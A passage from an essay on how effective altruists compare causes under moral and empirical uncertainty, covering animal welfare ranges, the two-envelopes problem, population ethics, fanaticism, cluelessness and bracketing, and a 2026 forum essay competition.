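In 2024 Bob Fischer, who led the project, published a revised version as a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. Its averages for pigs and chickens are both about 0.4, and its figure for shrimp is more than twice the earlier one. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the main finding is that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than the worst human pain. In a comment on *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, he said that the project now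 endorses only what is in the book, and that people should focus on orders of magnitude, not precise numbers.

#### What a hen's year out of a cage is worth

Rethink Priorities gives an example of how to use a welfare range. Suppose a hen in a cage is half as badly off as a hen can be, and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter as badly off. Moving her from the cage to the barn improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range. If her range is a tenth of a human's, a year in the barn instead of the cage is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 DALYs.

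The table applies this to several possible ranges and compares the hen with a child whose death would count as 60 DALYs. The last column shows the most a campaign could spend per year that a hen lives out of a cage and still do as much good per dollar as bed nets at $5,500 per life saved.

| Basis for the hen's range | Range | Hen-years worth one child's life | Break-even cost per hen-year |
|---|---|---|---|
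| Number of neurons | 0.0026 | About 94,000 | 6 cents |
| Rethink Priorities' example | 0.1 | 2,400 | $2.29 |
| Original median estimate | 0.332 | About 720 | $7.61 |
| The book's average | 0.4 | 600 | $9.17 |

Researchers can study how much a campaign spends, how many retailers keep their promises and how hens behave in barns. Disagreement about the range matters more than any of these, because it alone changes the answer by a factor of about 150.

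#### Doubts about the ranges

In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) explains why many effective altruists are too confident in the project's estimates. Some species may score low only because few scientists have studied them. The main model also records whether a species has a trait but not how much of it, so shrimp and bonobos can both count as "social". If the researchers had listed 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen, cognitively complex animals would probably have had a larger lead. Counting neurons is not obviously better, because many neurons may contribute to reasoning rather than feeling.

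Fischer agreed with all of this. He replied that the corrections would raise the figures for fish and lower others, and that the project's "toy models" make sense only alongside a more general view. On that view, if welfare consists of pleasure and pain, other animals are probably not very different from us, and anyone who thinks there is a large difference has to justify it. That starting assumption accounts for much of the result, because someone who assumed a large difference and asked for evidence of similarity could arrive at much lower numbers from the same studies.

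The method also gives strange results when extended. *Effects on microorganisms* applies some of the project's assumptions to bacteria and finds that together they could have thousands of trillions of times as much welfare as humanity. Fischer answered that the models were never meant for organisms that are extremely unlikely to be sentient, though he admitted he had no precise cut-off. This is a fair restriction on a practical tool, but it makes the researchers' judgement about where to stop part of the method.

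The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth also weighted individuals by their capacity for pleasure, and his example gives another reason for caution. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) recounts that he ranked species by an "order of evolution" and then used the same order to give some groups of humans more weight than others. Rethink Priorities avoids this by giving all humans the same welfare range. But its principle that equal welfare counts equally would not have stopped Edgeworth, who could have accepted it and still claimed that some people had less capacity for welfare. He was wrong about the facts, and anyone who weights individuals by capacity needs to be very careful when judging whose capacities are smaller.

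#### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose a donor thinks a hen's welfare is equally likely to count for 0.01 or 1 of a human's. The obvious step is to take the average:

½ × 0.01 + ½ × 1 = 0.505

Helping ten hens is then about five times as good as helping one person to the same degree. But the donor could have measured everything in hens instead. A person is then worth either 100 hens or 1, which averages 50.5:

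½ × 100 + ½ × 1 = 50.5

A hen is now worth 1/50.5, or about 0.02, of a person, so helping the one person is about five times as good as helping the ten hens. The conclusion has reversed even though the donor's beliefs are the same in both calculations.

The name comes from a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. If yours contains £100, the other has £50 or £200, which seems to average £125, so you should apparently switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

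In the hen example, the choice of unit determines which possibility has more at stake. The possibility that hens matter as much as people dominates the average if a person is always worth 1, but the possibility that people matter a hundred times as much dominates if a hen is always worth 1.

Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* argues that the solution depends on what the donor is unsure about. If the donor is sure that only the intensity of pain matters, and knows how intense human pain is but not how intense a hen's is, then a person has the same value however intense the hen's pain turns out to be, so 0.505 is correct. But if the donor knows how both brains work and can't decide whether a small brain's pain matters as much as a large one's, the choice is between two moral theories, and nothing determines whether a person has the same value under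 both. The paper concludes that the donor should not take an average in this second case.

*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues for measuring moral weight in human units. We know from our own experience that suffering is bad, and learning more about the brain wouldn't make a headache matter any less. We don't know how closely a hen's experience resembles ours, which is a factual question. Hen units also fail if there is any chance that hens feel nothing, because the expected value of a person, measured in hens, would then be infinite.

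One reader of *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* objected that an alien could reason the same way. If a human and an alien are each unsure whether the other feels half or twice as much, each will conclude that the other matters 1.25 times as much. This is odd but not contradictory, because each has evidence about a different mind. The reader gives a better example, someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain and so has no experience to use as a unit.

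For someone who accepts hedonism and gives equal welfare equal weight, most of the remaining uncertainty is factual, so averaging in human units is reasonable. But many people who hesitate to prioritise hens also doubt those assumptions. In a comment on *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, Fischer acknowledged that welfare ranges are not overall judgements of how much it matters to help different animals, and that they become moral weights only under contentious assumptions.

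### Present and future people

Comparing hens with people at least involves individuals who exist. Some of the largest claims in effective altruism concern people who may never be born, and these claims depend on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people live.

Suppose that $1 million could either save 200 children with bed nets or reduce the chance of human extinction this century by one in 100 million. About eight billion people are alive, so the second option saves 80 of them on average. If humanity would otherwise go on to include another trillion people, it also makes 10,000 future lives possible on average. (The figures are invented, and whether anyone can estimate real ones is a separate problem.)

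| Theory | What the future lives add | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | All the welfare in them | Preventing extinction |
| Person-affecting view | Nothing, since nobody is worse off for never existing | Bed nets |
| Average view | A gain only if future people are better off than the average | Depends on how well off they are |
| Critical-level view | Only welfare above a set level | Depends on the level |

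The total view counts adding a happy person to the world as a gain, just like making an existing person happier. Its best-known difficulty is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A world of ten billion people with 80 units of welfare each has 800 billion units in total, while a world of a trillion people with 1 unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, has a trillion. The total view ranks the second world higher, which most people find very hard to accept.

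On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. This fits the common belief that a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody. But in its simplest form, the view also gives them no reason to avoid having a child who would live in constant agony. Many of its defenders therefore say that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Extinction then starts to look attractive, because if one future life in a thousand would be miserable, the second option in the example creates 10 miserable lives on average, and the other 9,990 do not offset them.

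Person-affecting views also have trouble with policies that affect who is born. Suppose a government uses up a country's soil, and this changes when people meet and have children. In two hundred years everyone there will be poor, but none of them would have existed under a better policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy made none of them worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that adding a tormented person can improve a world of torment. If the average is −60, adding someone at −50 raises it. On a critical-level view with the level set at 10, adding a hundred people at 5 counts as a loss of 500 and adding one person at −100 as a loss of 110, so it would be better to add the one tormented person than a hundred people with modestly good lives. Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population can satisfy all of a short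 list of conditions that each seem hard to deny, so anyone who ranks populations has to accept something implausible.

These theories affect more familiar causes too. *Are you sure you want to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation?* sets out five views about creating and ending lives and suggests that, on each, donors should be tempted by something other than bed nets. If parents have fewer children when fewer of them die, saving one child means another is never born. That makes no difference on a person-affecting view, but it cancels part of the benefit on the total view.

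More evidence would not settle which theory the donor should accept. It matters a great deal to someone who already holds the total view, because the comparison then depends on how much the project reduces the risk. Someone who holds a simple person-affecting view would need to know only that the project saves 80 existing people and the nets save 200.

### Acting without agreement

An effective altruist who is unsure how much hens and future people matter morally still has to choose what to fund. One approach is to put all the moral theories on a common scale and calculate each option's expected value, weighting its value under each theory by the probability that the theory is correct.

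It is difficult to find a common scale for different moral theories. Reducing Suffering gives the example of Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies painfully of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian rates his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A negative utilitarian thinks his suffering outweighs his happiness ten to one, which could be written as +10 and −100 or as +0.1 and −1. Both pairs express the same view of Jim's life. But if each theory has a 50 per cent chance of being true, his life is worth −40.5 on average using the first pair and +4.05 using the second.

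Some philosophers propose rescaling the theories so that each has the same amount at stake. This stops a theory from winning just because its values are expressed in larger numbers. With only two options, however, the method amounts to a vote weighted by how likely the donor thinks each theory is. In the choice between ten hens and one person, the result would be a tie if the donor thought both theories equally likely. If the donor thought it 51 per cent likely that hens matter as much as people, the method would favour the hens, however much was at stake for the person under the other theory.

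#### Dividing the money

Worldview diversification avoids the common scale by dividing the budget. Under Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) set aside money for several sets of beliefs about what matters and looked for the best grants by the standards of each. *Solution to the two envelopes problem* quotes a 2018 post in which Karnofsky considered how to divide funds between a "human-centric" view and an "animal-inclusive" one. If value was measured in human lives, a 10 per cent chance that the animal-inclusive view was right would direct a great deal of money to chickens. If it was measured in chicken lives, a 10 per cent chance that the human-centric view was right would have almost the same effect as certainty that it was. He found human units more intuitive but was troubled that there was no clear principle for choosing them.

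A funder who divides money among views according to how probable each one is does not need either unit, and is sure to do something worthwhile on every view it takes seriously. Large funders also have reason to spread their money because the best grants in any one area run out. The method is less suitable for someone with $500, who won't exhaust any cause. Fixed shares can also be wasteful. Suppose a funder has a human-centric budget and an animal-inclusive budget of $10 million a year each. This year an opportunity makes money for hens go three times as far as normal, and next year the same happens with malaria. With fixed shares, each cause gets 10 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 40 units of good over the two years. If the funder lends the malaria money to the hen budget this year and repays it next year, each cause gets 20 × 3 = 60.

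A moral parliament allows that kind of exchange. The donor imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability, and asks what its members would agree to. Reducing Suffering prefers this to averaging. If one faction thought a chicken counts two-thirds as much as a human and another thought it counts a tenth as much, they could bargain over the money without agreeing on a number. Both would accept the loan in the example, since each gets more of what it wants.

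Bargaining helps less when the options can't be divided, as when only one of two buttons can be pressed. The donor also has to decide which theories get seats in the moral parliament. Someone who thinks it 20 per cent likely that we owe more to our compatriots would have to give that theory a fifth of the seats, and its delegates would presumably ask for some of the money to be spent at home. A parliament that represents all of the donor's moral doubts may therefore be less impartial than effective altruism is. A parliament limited to impartial theories can divide the money set aside for effective altruism, but it can't help the donor decide how much to set aside.

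#### Refusing to compare

Some critics conclude that the comparisons make no sense. They may argue that saving a life, relieving depression and freeing a hen from a cage are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. On this view, no number of hens correctly equals a child, and effective altruists who calculate one are only writing down their own assumptions and may also come to favour whatever is easiest to measure. The critics may add that, since nothing does the most good, people might as well give to the homeless person they pass on the way to work.

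Chappell thinks the last step is a fallacy. Unclear trade-offs mean only that it will sometimes be difficult to tell which option is best, not that all options are equally good or that people should stop trying to help more rather than less. Restoring sight to two thousand people is better than providing one guide dog, however we value the welfare of hens. He also denies that the homeless person and a distant stranger represent different values. The value in both cases is helping people, though the homeless person is easier to see.

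He is right about the inference and about many choices between one stranger and another. But his point about apples and oranges does not extend to comparing a hen with a child, or a child with a person who may never exist, and effective altruists disagree most about those comparisons. The critic may be correct that some of them have no answer. If so, "the most good" does not always identify a single option, and effective altruists have to settle for the weaker rule of avoiding any option that is worse than another on every weighting they find reasonable.

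That rule still excludes many options. Suppose a donor thinks a hen's welfare range could reasonably be anywhere from 0.0026 to 0.4 of a human's, and accepts the other assumptions behind the break-even costs. At every value in that range, a campaign to get hens out of cages does more good than bed nets if it costs 3 cents per hen-year, and less if it costs $20. If it costs $1, the donor will have to settle on a rough value for the hen's welfare range, divide the money, or accept that neither choice would be a mistake.

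## Choosing when consequences are unknown

A donor who has put rough values on saving a child and freeing a hen still doesn't know what a donation will achieve. Effective altruists usually deal with this by comparing expected values, so they prefer a project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people to one that is sure to save 10.

Over many choices, this policy almost always does better than playing safe. If a foundation made 200 grants like the risky one, with independent results, it would save 20,000 people on average, while 200 safe grants would save 2,000. The chance that the risky grants would do worse is less than one in a million. A donor making only one grant also has a reason to choose the risky project. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger and nobody knows which ten the safe project would reach. Each person has a 10 per cent chance of survival with the risky project and a 1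 per cent chance with the safe one, so all of them would want the donor to take the risk.

These arguments don't justify every gamble with a high expected value. Wins and losses even out only for someone who can keep betting after a loss, and Bankman-Fried's repeated bet on a second Earth would almost certainly end with nothing. Calculating expected value also requires probabilities, which donors have to estimate.

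### Estimates that look too good

Someone who picks the highest of many estimates will usually be disappointed. Suppose 100 charities each do 1 unit of good per dollar, and an evaluator's estimates follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of 3. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 will average about 8.5. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse.

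The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and to pull noisy estimates further. If both the evaluator's prior expectation and the errors follow bell curves, the correction is:

corrected value = prior mean + [prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

Suppose the good that charities do has a mean of 1 unit and a variance of 1, and an evaluator estimates that one charity does 10 units, with an error variance of 9. The correction keeps 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1 of the 9-unit gap between the estimate and the mean, so the corrected value is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 units. The correction can also change which charity ranks first.

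| Charity | Estimate | Error variance | Fraction | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Well studied | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Karnofsky used this reasoning in 2011 to explain why GiveWell didn't take expected-value estimates literally and preferred charities with strong evidence. But if all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction moves each one toward the average without changing their order. The donor should still choose the charity with the highest estimate, but expect it to do less good than estimated.

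The correction depends heavily on the prior. If the prior has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, a charity ten times as good as average is nine standard deviations above the mean, and so practically impossible. Yet in Ord's example, eye surgery cures two thousand times as many people per dollar as guide dogs help. If charities differ by factors of ten, the evaluator should calculate in powers of ten. Suppose the typical charity does 1 unit of good, and both the charities and the errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten. An estimate of 1,000 then shrinks to about 32, which would still be an excellent charity. Evaluators have reasonable data on how much health programmes differ, but hardly any on projects to prevent catastrophes, so for those projects they have to guess both the prior and the size of the error.

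### Tiny chances of enormous value

Shrinkage is a good reason to ignore a stranger who promises to save a quadrillion lives in return for your wallet, since people can make promises of any size without evidence. But shrinkage doesn't help when the probability is tiny but well supported. Suppose a donor can either save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 1,000 lives saved, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept every gamble of this kind, provided the prize is large enough.

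Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous payoffs. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new tickets, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each trade seems excellent. After 50,000 trades the ticket is worth 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, so the person will almost certainly die without getting even the one year they started with.

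Someone who wants to keep the year must refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Refusing a trade means that, at some point, a slight increase in risk outweighs any gain, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this implication timid and theories that accept all the trades reckless. They conclude that every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive, and find all three unpalatable.

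Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 by identifying further problems with rejecting it. One way to reject it is to hold that value levels off, so that each additional happy life adds less to the world than the one before. The value of saving a life then depends on how many good lives there have already been. A donor choosing between a safe programme and a risky one might need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, although neither programme can affect them. Wilkinson also shows that people who reject fanaticism may have to prefer the safe option while they are uncertain about such distant events, even though they know they would prefer the risky one whatever they learned.

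A simpler solution is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men ignore. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a much lower threshold in 2019. People do ignore minute risks all the time, and if they didn't, they might have to spend all their money on the basis of the most far-fetched story they couldn't quite rule out. Fanaticism also has strange implications. A game that saves 2 lives with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on has an infinite expected value, so it is supposedly better than any result it could produce.

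Ignoring risks below a threshold probability causes trouble when many people do it. If ten million drivers each take a shortcut with a one-in-two-million chance of killing a pedestrian, about five pedestrians will die, but with a threshold of one in a million every driver may ignore the risk. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how one describes the outcomes. A one-in-100,000 risk of an accident is above the threshold, but if the accident is divided into a hundred different ways it could happen, each with a chance of one in ten million, every one of them may be ignored.

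This dispute affects effective altruism less than critics often suppose, because a donor's chance of success may be tiny for two different reasons. Suppose that spending $100 billion would reduce the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. A donor who contributes $1 million then reduces it by about one in 100 million. The donor's chance of making the difference is small because many others are contributing, and anyone who calls it negligible should say the same about a single voter's chance of deciding an election. The case is different if the whole $100 billion has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of achieving anything. A donor who turns down such a project is timid, but that seems a more tolerable fault than handing over a wallet to Pascal's mugger.

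### Effects that nobody can foresee

For most effects of an action, the evidence doesn't support any definite probability, even one as small as one in a trillion. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a story from the priest Max Tremmel, whose predecessor at Passau cathedral, Johann Kühberger, said he had rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the worst consequences of the rescue were far larger than the good Kühberger could see. Less dramatic acts also have consequences that last as long as history does, because they affect who meets whom and which children are born. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves us clueless about which actions are best if we have to judge them by all their consequences.

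In 2016 Hilary Greaves divided the problem into simple and complex cluelessness. Suppose you can help an old man cross the road or leave him to manage alone. Either choice will delay some drivers and change when they later conceive their children, and one of those children may become a tyrant. But you have no more reason to expect a tyrant if you help than if you don't. In cases of simple cluelessness like this one, the possibilities are symmetrical, so it is reasonable to let them cancel out and help the man.

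Donating bed nets is a case of complex cluelessness, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad indirect effects. Saving children may increase a country's population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer babies. A larger population may speed up economic growth or use up resources. Private donors may also weaken public health services by doing their work for them. These reasons do not mirror each other, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they balanced exactly, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

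One sign of complex cluelessness is that a small bonus doesn't settle the choice. If you had equal reason to choose either of two options, adding £1 to one would give you more reason to choose it. But an extra £1 wouldn't settle the choice for someone who can't decide whether a larger population would be good for the next thousand years.

#### The maximality rule

Mogensen thinks the evidence doesn't support any precise probabilities, so he considers it naive to reply that we can simply assign them and maximise expected value. He represents the donor's beliefs by the set of all probability assignments the donor regards as reasonable. Under the **maximality rule**, the donor should prefer A to B only if A has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set. If A has the higher expected value on some assignments and B on others, either choice is permissible.

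Suppose a donation has a sure benefit of 1, and its expected far-off effects range from −1,000 to +1,000, depending on which reasonable probability assignment one uses. Its total expected value ranges from −999 to +1,001. Not giving has a value of 0, so under the maximality rule the donor need not prefer giving. Increasing the sure benefit to 500 would change the range to −500 to +1,500, and the donor still would not have to prefer giving. The donor would have to prefer it only if the sure benefit were more than 1,000.

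Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a treat. Horton and Pummer's conditional duty, to give where the gift does the most good, seems to require choosing the nets. But if some reasonable probability assignments imply that the nets' long-run effects are much worse, a perfectly impartial donor may choose either charity.

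Mogensen concedes that the maximality rule can permit an option that isn't the best on any reasonable assignment, so long as no single alternative beats it on all of them. He claims only that the rule is plausible enough to be a problem, not that it is uniquely correct. He concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that takes the long run and our ignorance of it seriously and still supports effective altruists' usual priorities.

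### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises a more sweeping argument that he developed in a series of essays. It has three premises:

1. **Normative.** To be justified in preferring A to B on impartial altruistic grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value.
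2. **Conceptual.** If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no basis for expecting this. You should not replace the missing basis with a precise number, or always force yourself to make a best guess.
3. **Empirical.** Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds.

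The argument gets its name from our unawareness of many possible outcomes. No one has ever thought of some of them, and we can imagine others only vaguely. When we roll a die, we don't know which number will come up, but we can list all six. If we hope that humanity will settle other planets, we are imagining a category of futures, some wonderful and some terrible, that we can't list, let alone say how likely each one is.

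DiGiovanni also points out that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reverse their conclusions. A donor might start out thinking it is good to make poor people richer, then learn that richer people eat more factory-farmed meat, and then wonder whether farming reduces the number of wild animals that suffer. He thinks more reversals will probably follow, given how many there have already been.

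His conclusion covers only impartial altruism and other values with a similarly vast scope. Honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on the total consequences can still guide us.

#### Objections and replies

MacAskill and others have suggested that we should treat unknown effects as cancelling out, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is no reason to think they add up to exactly zero. Each new consideration we discover also changes what we should expect of those we haven't discovered, so the supposed symmetry disappears. This answer is convincing when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, as with bed nets, but less convincing against someone who says that the effects of helping an old man across the road cancel out.

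The argument may also seem to imply that we are clueless about everyday choices. People are unaware of some of the ways a sandwich could harm them, but they are not clueless about whether to eat lunch. DiGiovanni replies that we understand how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches safely, so any sensible way of filling in the gaps gives the same answer. We have neither the understanding nor the experience to judge the total consequences for the universe, and different ways of filling in those gaps give opposite answers. This difference is real but one of degree, so someone has to judge how much ignorance makes us clueless. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion is implausible if it covers every conceivable choice, using imaginary choices such as a button certain to make humanity vanish at once.

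A third objection is that our hunches about what does the most good are probably slightly better than random, and a slight advantage is enough to act on. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has checked such a hunch against the total consequences. Forecasters' success with elections and wars is weak evidence that we can judge the next million years, and we have to weigh it against evidence that our hunches are biased, for example towards possibilities we find interesting. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited criticism of the argument, and one reader replied that precise estimates work well in the short term and that nobody has identified a principled difference between the short term and the long term. The reader thought that a feeling of arbitrariness was no reason to give up precise estimates. DiGiovanni said his complaint was that someone who picks one number out of many has literally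 no reason for picking it, not that the choice feels arbitrary.

Chappell and Mogensen have both considered the simplest response, which is that some actions are so obviously better for the world than others that one of the premises must be false. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can see this directly, because judging how good an action is for the world would require weighing an enormous number of consequences. He is probably right. People who find it obvious that they should pull a child out of a pond have not estimated the effects on the distant future, so their confidence must come from something else. But this casts doubt on his normative premise, because it suggests that we can have a good reason to help someone without expecting anything in particular about the total consequences.

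### Bracketing

Bracketing is an attempt to identify that reason. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, starts from the common-sense idea that we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest.

They illustrate it with invented numbers for Mogensen's two charities. Future people lose 100 if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if the resources last. The chance that resources run out is 30 per cent if the donor pays for a wish, and between 30 and 80 per cent if the donor pays for nets.

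| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 5 | −60 to 15 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The total for nets may be higher or lower than 6, so the maximality rule permits either option. But only the effect on future people is unclear. If we bracket that effect, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

In **bottom-up bracketing**, we ask which option is better for each beneficiary, leave out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the benefits to the rest. In **top-down bracketing**, we look for the largest groups whose total benefits are clearly greater under one option or equal under both. We then choose an option if it is better for at least one of these groups and not worse for any of the others. Both methods lead us to choose the nets, but they can disagree. In the next case, nobody has any idea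 how likely a certain event is.

| | If it happens | If it doesn't | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Bill 10, Cleo 0 | Ann 1, Bill 0, Cleo 10 | 11 |
| Option B | Ann 0, Bill 0, Cleo 20 | Ann 0, Bill 20, Cleo 0 | 20 |

Option A is better for Ann. Which option is better for Bill or for Cleo depends on the probability of the event. On the bottom-up method, we leave out Bill and Cleo and choose A for Ann's sake, although we know that B will produce more welfare whatever happens. On the top-down method, we choose B because the three people's combined welfare is clearly higher with it. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method for this reason.

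The top-down method also has an odd implication. Suppose we add Dev, who is in the same position as Ann, and split the four people into two pairs, Ann with Bill and Cleo with Dev. The method favours A for each pair but B for all four people. Kollin and colleagues accept this because Bill and Cleo provide a clear reason to choose B only when we consider them together.

Both methods can also rank options in a circle, as in this example:

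| | Ann | Bill | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 0 to 10 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 0 to 10 |
| Option C | 0 to 10 | 1 | 2 |

Between A and B, only Ann's comparison is clear, so A ranks higher. Between B and C, only Bill's is clear, so B ranks higher. Between C and A, only Cleo's is clear, so C ranks higher. Someone who followed these rankings one at a time might keep trading, pay a little for each trade and end up with a worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues reply that all three options are permissible when all three are available, and that a natural extension of bracketing to a series of choices avoids the losing trades. People who use bracketing can therefore avoid this exploitation, but they must still give up the idea that the rankings show which option is *better*. Kollin and colleagues suggest treating them as rankings of what to choose.

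If bracketing works, it favours helping people now over trying to improve the distant future, because distant effects are the ones we are most likely to leave out. But it may be harder to apply than it looks in the table. A donation to fight malaria will probably be good for some future people and bad for others, so we can't treat them as a single beneficiary. It will also change which people are born, so there may be no individual whose welfare we can compare with and without the donation. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time in place of people, but it is harder to see why we should owe anything to a region.

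### The 2026 competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum offered up to $50,000 for a decisive objection to DiGiovanni's argument or a solution to the problem it raises. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, another author of the bracketing paper. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that the judges received 76 essays and gave ordinary prizes to three, but did not award the large prize. The essays had not significantly changed their minds. All three judges had helped to develop the problem, so their verdict is well informed but hardly neutral.

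#### Tossing a coin

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), Elliott Thornley imagines that you are so clueless about a claim that its probability could reasonably be below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. You can take a gamble that saves 100 people if the claim is true, take one that saves 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble is better than the certain rescue on every reasonable probability, but you could toss a fair coin to choose between them. You would then save 50 people on average whatever the claim's probability, so the coin toss is better than saving one person even under the maximality rule.

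Mathematically, under standard assumptions, if an option isn't the best on any reasonable probability assignment, some random mixture of other options beats it on all of them. Thornley concludes that we are justified in preferring some actions to others, and that we should avoid actions that are not the best on any reasonable assignment. In practice, he suggests choosing the action with the highest expected value, using the probabilities you would give if forced to name numbers.

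His practical example was a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. He argued that no amount of reflection would show that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so $5 couldn't be the best option. In the comments he conceded that this test fails, because $5 might tie with nearby amounts for best. The remaining test is whether reflection could show that no other option is better, which is much harder to determine.

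Clifton also didn't think that an action being best on one reasonable assignment was enough reason to override other moral views, since the same action may be terrible on another. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one assignment, while leaving to campaign for a pause would be much better on another. And he found it odd to prefer the coin toss, because once the coin has landed, you no longer prefer the gamble it selected to the certain rescue.

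Thornley's argument shows that the conclusion is too strong if it covers every possible pair of actions. But it helps a donor much less in choosing between nets and wishes, because each could well be best on some reasonable assignment.

#### Degrees of support

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which Magnus Vinding published under a pseudonym, objects to the maximality rule's demand for unanimity. If a thousand reasonable probability assignments favour A by a wide margin and one favours B slightly, the rule ranks neither option above the other. Removing that one assignment would make A clearly better under the rule.

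Vinding suggests that support comes in degrees. One measure he considers takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The donation with a range of −999 to +1,001 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 1,000, so its advantage over doing nothing is only 0.001. A donation with a range of −10 to +1,000 has a midpoint of 495 and a half-width of 505, so its advantage is 0.98. The maximality rule treats the two donations alike, which seems to waste information.

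Clifton objected that adding the same background effects to both options can reverse the result. Vinding gave an example with four probability assignments:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

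The background adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options, yet it changes which one has the higher midpoint, from A to B. Vinding said that this might be acceptable, and that other measures might avoid it.

In a more damaging reply, DiGiovanni says he sees no reason to think that the top of a real option's range is further from zero than the bottom, and that if the ends of the range are hopelessly vague, so is the midpoint. Vinding thinks the arguments for some strategies, such as doing research and building up resources for later use, are clearly better, partly because these strategies prepare us for considerations we haven't yet thought of. DiGiovanni answers that their unintended effects could still outweigh this benefit. Vinding's method is an improvement only for donors who can roughly place the ends of the range.

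#### One person at a time

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), which won the other second prize, defends choosing A in the case of Ann, Bill and Cleo. Ann has a clear complaint if we choose B, while Bill and Cleo have none about either choice. The essay argues that if our reasons to help come from individual people, we should find out what each person has reason to want before adding anything up.

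This also answers DiGiovanni's worry that we could get whatever result we like by choosing how to divide consequences into "clear" and "unclear". Individual people are a natural unit, not one chosen to favour malaria nets. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up method, although he thought moments of a person's life might be a better unit than whole people. He still doubted that any well-motivated form of bracketing would tell donors what to do. Mogensen noted that the method depends on how we identify people across different possible futures.

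Choosing A is nonetheless hard to defend. Someone who chooses it knows that Bill and Cleo will have 10 units between them instead of 20, and that Ann will gain only 1. Either Bill or Cleo will end up 20 units worse off than under B, and it seems a poor answer to tell that person we ignored them because we didn't know which of the two they would be.

### An incoherent goal or an unusable one

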